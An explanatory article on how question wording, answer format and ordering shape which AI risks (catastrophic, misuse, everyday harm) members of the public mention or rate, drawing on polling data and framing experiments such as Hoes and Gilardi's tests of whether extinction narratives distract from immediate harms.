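# How the framing of questions shapes the AI risks that the public raises

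## What counts as framing, and how can it change which risks people mention?

In research on public opinion, framing is the wording, context, answer format and starting material that make some considerations more prominent than others when people answer a question. It can change which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) people mention. Someone asked "What worries you about the AI that your employer, your bank or your doctor uses?" will probably mention jobs, mistakes and personal data. If asked an hour later "What worries you about AI that becomes more capable than any human?", the same person may talk about losing control of machines, despite having learned nothing new in between and answered honestly both times.

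Polling firms, governments, universities, think tanks and companies ask the public about AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew partly on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They warned that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling methods and timing. Sampling determines who answers, but even a perfectly representative sample can give different answers when a question is framed differently.

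Framing matters more once somebody acts on the answers. Some organisations want public input to help set an alignment target, meaning the values, rules or preferences that developers train an AI system to follow. If the results change when only the framing changes, these organisations have to decide which version of the public's view to use. The size of that change is the public-input exercise's framing sensitivity.

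### Exercises, risks and kinds of answer

An engagement exercise is any organised attempt to learn what the public thinks about AI. A poll asks a sample of people a fixed set of questions. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different wordings or materials and compares their answers, so researchers can attribute a difference too large for chance to the version respondents saw. In public voting on statements, participants agree or disagree with short sentences such as "AI should never decide who gets a loan", and can often add their own. Organisers enter the first few, known as seed statements, so that early participants have something to vote on. A mini-public is a group chosen by lot to reflect the population. Its members learn about the subject, discuss it and make recommendations. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly.

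Framing enters these exercises at different points. In a poll, it comes mostly from the questions, their order and the answer options. In public voting, much of it comes from the seed statements. In a mini-public, it comes from the task that organisers set, the briefing papers and the choice of speakers.

The risks that people raise fall into three broad classes. Catastrophic risk is harm on the scale of human extinction, mass death or lasting loss of human control, for instance because people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as fraud, disinformation or attacks. For example, a swindler might clone a woman's voice and ring her parents for money. Everyday harm occurs in ordinary life and doesn't require a malicious user. It includes job loss, bias, error, loss of privacy and overreliance. For example, recruitment software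 might pass over older applicants.

A terrorist's use of AI to design a virus that kills millions fits two of these definitions, because misuse is defined by intent and catastrophic risk by scale. Researchers need a rule for such cases before they start sorting the public's answers. The simplest rule is to count the answer in both classes. Without a rule, the way researchers sort answers can change the totals, just as the wording of the question can.

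The kind of answer an exercise collects also matters. Voicing a risk means mentioning it unprompted, and rating a risk means scoring it when the question names it. A woman who tells an interviewer that she fears a caller using AI to imitate her daughter has voiced a misuse risk. If the interviewer then asks her to score the danger of human extinction from 0 to 10 and she says 8, she has rated a risk she never brought up. Neither answer states what she values, which may be her family's safety or being able to trust a voice on the telephone.

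### Equivalence, emphasis, format and order

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words, such as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

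*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) argues that results like this are more fragile than their fame suggests. They look damaging because the programmes are the same in both versions, but the effect tends to disappear when people give a reason for their choice, for example. In Druckman's own experiment with students, 68% chose the certain option in the "save" version and 24% in the "die" version, a gap of 44 percentage points. When the certain option was labelled with the respondent's own political party and the gamble with the opposing party, the figures were 74% and 59%, a gap of 15 points. Respondents have no such cue on questions about AI where parties have taken no clear side.

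Reacting differently to equivalent wordings may even be sensible in some cases. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) notes that the choice of wording can convey information about the speaker. An official who tells the public that a system fails in 10% of cases, rather than that it works in 90%, may be hinting at a low opinion of it.

Emphasis framing draws attention to one aspect of a subject, such as jobs, fairness or extinction. According to a review that Brugman cites, about nine in ten frames tested in political communication experiments are emphasis frames. Three of these framings recur in discussion of AI. An opportunity framing presents AI as a source of growth, productivity and new work. An ethics framing treats it as a matter of fairness, rights and responsibility, and an existential-risk framing treats it as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

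These three framings describe different things, so people can logically respond to each differently. Druckman gives the example of a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. People may support the group's right to march when they think about free speech and oppose it when they think about public safety. Their preference changes because they are weighing a different consideration, and Druckman writes that such effects "do not violate preference invariance", the principle that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how a choice is presented. By the same reasoning, a person can welcome faster AI development after reading about medical jobs and hesitate after reading about extinction without being irrational.

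Even reasonable answers can mislead readers, because organisers choose what to emphasise. If they publish only the answers to an existential-risk framing, readers will mistake one set of considerations for the whole of public opinion. Reporting can also add emphasis after the survey is over. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the opposite, and 43% thought the two were about equal. A report of only the first two figures suggests that pessimists outnumber optimists by two to one, but omits the largest group.

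The answer format is also part of framing, and it can affect answers even when the description of the subject stays the same. People given an empty text box can write whatever comes to mind, while people given a list of ten risks rate each one on a scale. Asking people to pick the single greatest danger makes them compare risks, which the other two formats don't require.

The order of questions can also change people's answers, even when the wording stays the same. In a well-known American experiment, 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters into the United States when that question came first. The share rose to 73% among people who had just been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Druckman classes this effect as closer to emphasis framing, because the earlier question introduces a new consideration, treating both sides alike. A pollster who asks about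 human extinction just before an open question on AI worries can expect the first question to influence the answers in a similar way.

### Answers as samples of considerations

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered a general explanation for such effects. In their view, most people have no ready-made opinions as detailed as survey questions demand. Instead, people have considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other, and on most issues these conflict. A question brings some of these considerations to mind, and the respondent averages across them to answer. Chance partly determines which ones come to mind, but those the person has thought about recently are more likely to. A questionnaire can therefore change people's answers just by mentioning a related topic.

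Their evidence came largely from a 1987 survey that questioned 457 Americans in May and 360 of them again in June. Some respondents answered a policy question and then reported what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Others had to talk through the main ideas in the question before they answered, and roughly 75% of them showed some ambivalence. The extra thought brought out conflicting views that a quick answer would have hidden.

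One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in the first interview because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. Across the whole survey, the consistency of people's remarks within one interview barely predicted whether they would give the same answer in the next. Confidence in an answer is therefore poor evidence that the person has a settled view.

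In this model, people's answers vary but still reflect real differences in opinion. Zaller and Feldman imagine one person with 80% liberal and 20% conservative considerations on an issue, and a second person with the proportions reversed. If each answers from a single consideration drawn at random, both will sometimes contradict themselves, but over many interviews the first will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and the second 20%. The model also implies that framing should mainly move people who are torn. Zaller and Feldman cite research that fits this prediction. On several issues, changing the question order shifted the answers of people with mixed feelings about a matter important to them by an average of 19 points, but did not affect other people's answers.

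Researchers disagree about whether emphasis framing works by making ideas easier to recall. Druckman points to experiments by Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and colleagues, who found no evidence that it does. Their respondents seemed to think consciously about how important each consideration was. This is a serious objection to the recall explanation when the outcome is an overall opinion, such as support for a rally. It is a weaker objection when people are asked to list their worries, because a worry has to come to mind before they can mention it.

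### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

An older explanation for unstable answers, which Zaller and Feldman recount, came from the political scientist Philip Converse. He argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful opinion on the issues that divide politicians, and choose an option almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. The raw figures give this some support. On two typical questions put to the same Americans six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Zaller and Feldman reply that the teacher clearly had several conflicting opinions about public spending.

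Psychologists who study choice reached a related view, that people may construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews about 25 years of experiments in which two logically equivalent ways of asking produced opposite rankings. In one experiment, 67% of people who chose between two road safety programmes preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. According to Slovic, the results differ because people look for a good reason when they choose, and saving lives is an excellent one, whereas filling in a number makes them work out a trade-off.

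This finding is a bigger problem for anyone collecting public values than the sampling account is. Under the sampling account, a person with 80% of their considerations on one side has a stable tendency, which repeated questions would eventually reveal. Repeating the road safety exercise would yield two stable but incompatible results, one for each method, and no one could tell from the data which is the true preference. Slovic quotes an earlier paper he co-wrote, which compares the designers of such surveys to architects who build "a defensible expression of value" rather than archaeologists who uncover one.

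Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that the shifts in preference that came with making a decision had faded after a week in one case and within 15 minutes in another. If worries about AI fade the same way, some of those that a framing brings out will be gone soon after the interview.

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences call for different treatment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems. In *Position*, they argue that a non-attitude carries no information about a person's values, while a constructed preference carries some. A man who scores a risk he has never thought about, just to be helpful, tells the pollster nothing about his values. If he works out on the spot that he minds unfair treatment more than slow service, he reveals part of what he cares about, even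 if another question would have led him to reveal a different part.

### A worked example

An invented case shows what sampling does to a list of worries. A person holds ten considerations about AI. One is catastrophic, that humans might lose control of it. Three concern misuse: cloned voices, faked political videos and automated hacking. The other six are everyday harms, namely redundancy, biased hiring, wrong medical advice, loss of privacy, children who let a chatbot do their thinking, and never reaching a human being on the telephone. An interviewer asks what worries this person about AI, and the person voices two of the ten, drawn at random. (The example borrows only the sampling step from Zaller and Feldman, whose respondents go on to average what they have sampled into a fixed answer.)

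The chance that neither of the two worries is catastrophic is 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%, so the person voices the catastrophic worry 20% of the time. The chance that neither is an everyday harm is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%, so the person voices at least one everyday harm about 87% of the time.

Now the interviewer opens with a passage about existential risk that gives the person three more catastrophic considerations. The person then has thirteen considerations, four of them catastrophic, and still voices two. The chance of voicing at least one catastrophic consideration becomes 1 − (9/13 × 8/12), or 54%, and the chance of voicing at least one everyday harm becomes 1 − (7/13 × 6/12), or 73%.

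| Class of risk | Considerations before | Chance of voicing at least one | Considerations after | Chance of voicing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 20% | 4 | 54% |
| Misuse | 3 | 53% | 3 | 42% |
| Everyday | 6 | 87% | 6 | 73% |

In a poll of 1,000 such people, mentions of everyday harm would fall from about 867 to about 731. Each person would still have all six everyday considerations in mind and, by assumption, care about each as much as before. Mentions would fall only because there are now more worries for the same two places. A newspaper that reported that the public had become less worried about jobs and privacy would be mistaken.

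The size of the drop depends on how many worries the person names. If the opening passage also led the person to name three worries instead of two, the chance of mentioning an everyday harm would be 88%, about the same as without the passage. If the question allowed only one answer, the passage would lower that chance from 60% to 46%.

A framing can also make people mention catastrophic risks more often without teaching them anything new. Suppose it adds no considerations but makes a person's one existing catastrophic worry four times as likely to come up as any other. The person then voices that worry 54% of the time, the same as in the previous example, and an everyday harm 78% of the time. A count of catastrophic mentions therefore cannot show whether a framing gave people a new fear or reminded them of an old one.

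This is why studies need to distinguish the risks people mention from how they rate those risks. If the interviewer had asked the same person to score job loss from 0 to 10, the answer could have been 7 with or without the opening passage, even though mentions of everyday harm fell by 14 points. Framing can also affect ratings. If people average over whatever is on their minds, a passage about extinction could raise or lower their score for job loss, and only a separate measurement will show whether it has.

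Each measure has a different weakness. Voicing misses concerns that people hold but don't happen to mention. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defended the sampling model from his earlier work, but thought he had neglected opinions that polls capture poorly and that people may act on later. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no such depth of feeling. Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Rating can detect a concern like this because the question names it, but it also collects scores from people who had never thought about the issue.

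## Which AI risks do people name unprompted, and which only when asked?

Few people name AI when they list likely causes of human extinction from memory. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults what would be most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, and gave them three blank spaces for their answers. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. When the polling firm YouGov asked the British public in 2023 to pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% picked AI or robots.

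These percentages are not directly comparable, because people gave different numbers of answers. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey filled all three blank spaces, whereas YouGov's 2023 totals suggest that most people picked only two causes from the list. Fewer picks mean lower percentages, so this difference alone should have made AI's percentage lower in the YouGov survey. The table roughly adjusts for this by assuming three answers per person in 2024 and two in 2023.

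| Cause of extinction | People who named it from memory (2024) | Share of all answers | People who picked it from a list (2023) | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 14% | 55% | 28% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 12% | 29% | 15% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| AI | 9% | 3% | 17% | 9% |

With that allowance, climate change is equally common in both formats, while AI is almost three times as common on the list. Nuclear war is also much more common on the list, probably because many people given a blank space just wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. 75% named either war or weapons of mass destruction. "Technology" also had its own category, and some people may have written it with AI in mind. The year between the surveys is harder to allow for, because neither organisation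 asked both questions at the same time. Still, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, got similar results with blank spaces, finding that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the gap and calls both speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may already think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see it listed as an acceptable answer. Which explanation is right affects how to interpret the results, because people who choose AI from the list would be making a new judgement in the first case and reporting an existing worry in the second.

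An older American poll gives weak evidence that some people are embarrassed to say they think AI could cause human extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to do so within ten years, and estimated that 9% of the population thought it at least moderately likely. It also asked them to guess how many Americans held that view. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%. People who hide a belief that seems odd have less reason to hide it when guessing what others think, so the higher guesses could mean that some respondents hid their own view. Rethink Priorities points out that people may also overestimate how many others believe such things.

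The questions in both British surveys mentioned extinction, so the 9% are people who think of AI when asked about the end of humanity. Researchers would need a different question to find out how many people think of extinction when asked about AI.

### Worries about AI in people's own words

For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. It asked the 57% who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information, 17% people's ability to control it, and 11% its use for crime and other malicious purposes.

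Some of the 17% who mentioned control were worried about something other than catastrophe. Pew quotes one man who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI and to cope with the upheaval it causes. The 17% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many gave loss of control to machines as their main reason. It is a share of the 57% of US adults who rated the risks as high, so it amounts to about one in ten US adults. Pew asked only for the main reason, so the answers don't show how many people had extinction as their second worry.

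Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers far more people, but a less representative group. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of it, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer first asked what they hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". People voiced 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and about 11% voiced none. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. One person could count towards several, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

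| Class of risk | Pew, main reason for rating the risks as high | Anthropic, concerns voiced in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm | Erosion of abilities and connections 27% | Unreliability 27%, jobs and the economy 22%, loss of autonomy 22%, loss of thinking skills 16%, bias 5% |
| Everyday harm or misuse | Inaccurate information 18% | Misinformation 14%, surveillance and privacy 13% |
| Misuse | Crime and other nefarious uses 11% | Malicious use 13% |
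| Catastrophic risk | Control of AI 17% (only partly catastrophic) | Existential risk 7% |

The classes overlap, since Anthropic's category of malicious use includes bioweapons. Everyday harms still rank highest in both studies, and only 7% of Anthropic's interviewees mentioned existential risk, even though that category covered uncontrollable AI as well as extinction.

Anthropic interviewed regular users of Claude, and their experience of its mistakes helps to explain why unreliability was their most common concern. The company also notes that asking about hopes first may have led people to dwell on the positive. Open questions can, though, turn up worries that a pollster might leave off a list. For example, 12% of interviewees were concerned that AI is too restricted.

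The counting rule matters as well. In the same set of interviews, Anthropic found that 27% of people raised unreliability when it counted only answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when it counted anyone who discussed the problem at any point.

### The same harms on a list

People express many more worries when they see them listed. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, around the time of the interviews (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Counting everyone who was at least somewhat worried, the most common worries were job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%).

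In the interviews, only about 25% of North Americans voiced a concern about jobs or the economy. The interviewees were Claude users, who had already found AI useful enough to keep using it, but that explains only part of the gap between the interviews and the YouGov survey. Among Americans in the survey who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, still more than twice the share in the interviews.

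The gap may be even wider for catastrophic risk. Each harm on the list, including AI "going rogue", worried at least a quarter of the Americans surveyed, whereas 7% of interviewees worldwide voiced existential risk. With every harm scoring that high, some of the answers probably reflect non-attitudes (answers given without a real opinion) rather than real worries.

People express concern about bias, like extinction, much more often when asked about it than they bring it up themselves. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2023 poll of about 1,000 registered US voters in which 56% were very or extremely concerned about racial or gender bias in AI, and 50% about AI causing human extinction. Yet only 5% of Anthropic's interviewees brought up bias. Discrimination and fairness also rarely came up when researchers asked almost 15,000 German adults an open question about which AI issues had concerned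 them most. Most people mention neither extinction nor bias unless asked, although some campaigners complain that talk of extinction drowns out talk of bias.

The format of a list can also reverse the order of two risks. In August and September 2023, British adults could pick up to three of nine risks, and 34% picked loss of human control over AI, while 23% picked cybercrime and terrorism. That October, another survey asked British adults how worried they were about each of three extreme risks. 70% were fairly or very worried about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, and 61% about losing control of power-seeking AI systems. Only the first survey made people choose between risks. The descriptions also differed, and an attack on the power grid may sound worse than "cybercrime".

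### What a direct question measures

In September 2026, a direct question about survival drew far more concern than any of the open questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In their day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good.

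The 73% shows that most people take the threat seriously enough to express concern when a pollster names it, but not that they think extinction is likely. The words "could potentially" cover even remote chances, and a person who puts the chance at 1% may well be concerned, given what is at stake. Concern can also mean several things, as Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 about a YouGov poll in which 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Respondents might have been reporting how probable they thought it was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt.

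Rethink Priorities therefore asked about these things separately in its poll of Americans that April. It found that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Only 4% picked AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. These figures are too old to describe opinion in 2026, but they show that polls of one population within a few weeks could produce anything from 4% to 46% on questions a headline writer might treat as the same.

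In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) separated likelihood from severity for a much wider range of dangers. They asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks, from bias and loss of privacy to terrorism and the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened. Voters generally rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. Relative to the other risks, voters also considered misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, more damaging than experts did.

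A single question about concern combines people's judgements of how likely a risk is and how severe it would be. A voter who thinks extinction is unlikely but terrible, and job losses are likely but bearable, could rate either as more concerning. Researchers who want to know why people are concerned have to ask about likelihood and severity separately.

Quinnipiac asked people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents as the greater worry, so the 33% who chose agents don't include people who worry about agents but worry more about misuse. In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible if many people worry about both dangers but more about misuse. Quinnipiac's own figures also suggest some overlap, since 73% were concerned about human survival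 and 52% chose misuse, which means at least 25% did both. The question also left out everyday harms, so someone whose main fear was losing their job had to pick one of two other dangers or give no opinion.

The question about daily life covers everyday harms, but the answers don't show which harms people have in mind. A driver who expects to lose work and a parent who fears for a child's schooling would give the same answer. The question also asks people to weigh harm against good, so someone who expects a lot of harm and slightly more good would count as an optimist.

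The survival figure may also reflect the poll's timing. According to Quinnipiac's announcement, the poll followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which had set off a debate about safety and economic advantage. These warnings may have made people think of catastrophic risk, much as an earlier question in a survey can. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely changed, from 55% in March, before the warnings, to 53% in September. If the warnings had an effect, it was probably on specific fears rather than on people's general view of AI, though only a survey experiment could measure it.

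Concern about extinction had also been rising among liberal Americans over a longer period. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A change in question wording is unlikely to explain a rise among liberals alone. The recall figures from 2023 and 2024 may therefore be lower than they would be today, at least among groups whose concern has grown.

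### Middle options and arguments inside the question

Pollsters can also change a result by adding a middle option. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys that ask for an overall view of AI in different ways. In Pew's survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle option. Quinnipiac's March question offered a choice between more harm and more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good. The negative shares are almost equal, but the positive share is nearly four times as large without a middle option.

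Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects on daily life, so their results don't establish that a middle option attracts mainly mild optimists. In British polls from 2023, by contrast, both sides were much smaller when many people chose the middle. In the survey mentioned earlier, 43% thought that risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. In another that October, 48% saw more risks and 38% more benefits, leaving 14% for any other answer. The format also affected how lopsided opinion looked, with pessimists outnumbering optimists by two to one in the first survey and by about five to four in the second.

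Some pollsters put arguments into the question itself. In July 2023, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, told voters that some policymakers wanted government regulation because industry would move too quickly, while others thought industry had more expertise and should regulate itself. Of these voters, 57% chose government regulation, 18% chose self-regulation and 26% were unsure. In another of their polls that month, 82% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. The questions are not equivalent, since a person can distrust both executives and the government. But the second poll gave only one side, and its result, seen alone, would make opinion look more settled than the first poll suggests. Dreksler and colleagues advise reading the full text of such questions before drawing conclusions, because the result may depend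 on how appealing each argument is.

Presenting both sides of an issue doesn't always change responses much. After more than 1,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov tested three versions of a question about the proposal. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and was 60% in the version that included a short statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a question that said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and included the view of others who disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower figure.

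Another comparison from the same poll casts doubt on that explanation. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, using almost the same words as a Monmouth University poll from that January. Monmouth found 55% in favour, and Rethink Priorities found 70%. If two polls can differ by 15 points on nearly identical questions, a difference of 7 to 10 points between differently worded questions could easily come from the samples or the dates.

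The way a question defines AI can also affect the answers. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities thinks Monmouth's description may have made people imagine hostile machines, although its own question also let people choose from more degrees of good and harm.

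### What stays the same

All of Roser's five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI, despite their different wordings. He included only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join, such as those that Rethink Priorities and YouGov use. Poor samples are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. But the share of people who are positive varies widely between the surveys, and none of them can show which risk makes people negative.

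A few years ago, whether the public seemed positive or negative about AI depended more on the wording of the question. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. Two British surveys from May of that year pointed in opposite directions. In one, adults rated the impact of AI on society on a scale from 0 to 10, and 41% rated it as positive and 27% as negative. In the other, YouGov asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about its impact, and 19% were optimistic and 35% pessimistic. Perhaps opinion has since become firm enough that a change of wording no longer reverses it. Pew's figures fit this idea, since concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

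Support for caution has been steadier. A pause had more supporters than opponents in every version of the question in 2023. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. People might choose to slow down because they fear extinction or because they fear losing their jobs, so we can't tell from a large majority for caution which risk the public most wants AI companies to reduce.

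## Does an existential-risk framing displace other concerns or add to them?

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention away from the harms that AI already causes. If it is right, an engagement exercise that opens with existential risk will make people seem less worried about bias, jobs or privacy than they are. Experiments so far have found little sign of this when people rate each risk separately. They provide much less evidence about what happens when people have to choose which risks to mention.

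### Who holds the distraction hypothesis

The hypothesis that an existential-risk framing displaces other concerns became prominent in 2023. That May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the technology's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on today's problems. The same month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

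*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also objected that warnings of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied that the editorial's position would push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future.

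Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats, and accused corporate laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary ones. Academic ethicists made a similar complaint about technology leaders, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. In 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* still contrasted speculation about superintelligence with job losses, bias and concentrated power, and called for immediate government action on the latter.

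These critics mix two claims. One is that people who read about extinction will worry less about being wrongly arrested or losing a job. The other is that regulators, funders and journalists will spend their limited time on extinction. Both of Nature's reasons concern institutions and companies, so they could be right even if reading about extinction didn't reduce anyone's everyday worries. Survey experiments can test only the first claim.

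### Three experiments with news headlines

In the largest test, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Their paper is titled *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, that June, had 4,800 Americans.

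In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. The headlines were all about existential threats for one group, immediate dangers for another, and AI's beneficial capabilities for the third. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. The "immediate" risks included bias, misinformation and job loss, so the category combines everyday harm with some misuse.

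Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions:

- **Capability:** how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the issue described.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was to occur within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it did occur.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that answers to it might mix up how likely a risk is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked all three questions.

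The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Because the researchers tested many predictions, they adjusted their p-values for the greater chance of false positives. A result with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 is usually treated as more than chance. The 95% intervals are approximate and calculated from the unadjusted p-values. Where the published p-value is 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it.

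| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
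| Immediate risks, capability | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

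The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, with a rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also rose, but only one of those rises was statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence against displacement than for fear of extinction spreading to other risks.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read headlines about existential threats thought immediate harms would have less impact, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. This effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment. The headlines also seemed to make people think immediate harms were more likely, so it is unclear whether their overall concern fell. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall in perceived impact, and its interval makes a drop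 of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Part of the difference may be because each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks in the second experiment but all of them in the third.

Overall, people in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated existential risks well below immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The researchers conclude that the public is much more concerned about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, objects that the ratings show only that people think extinction is less likely. The objection is fair, since concern depends on severity as well as likelihood.

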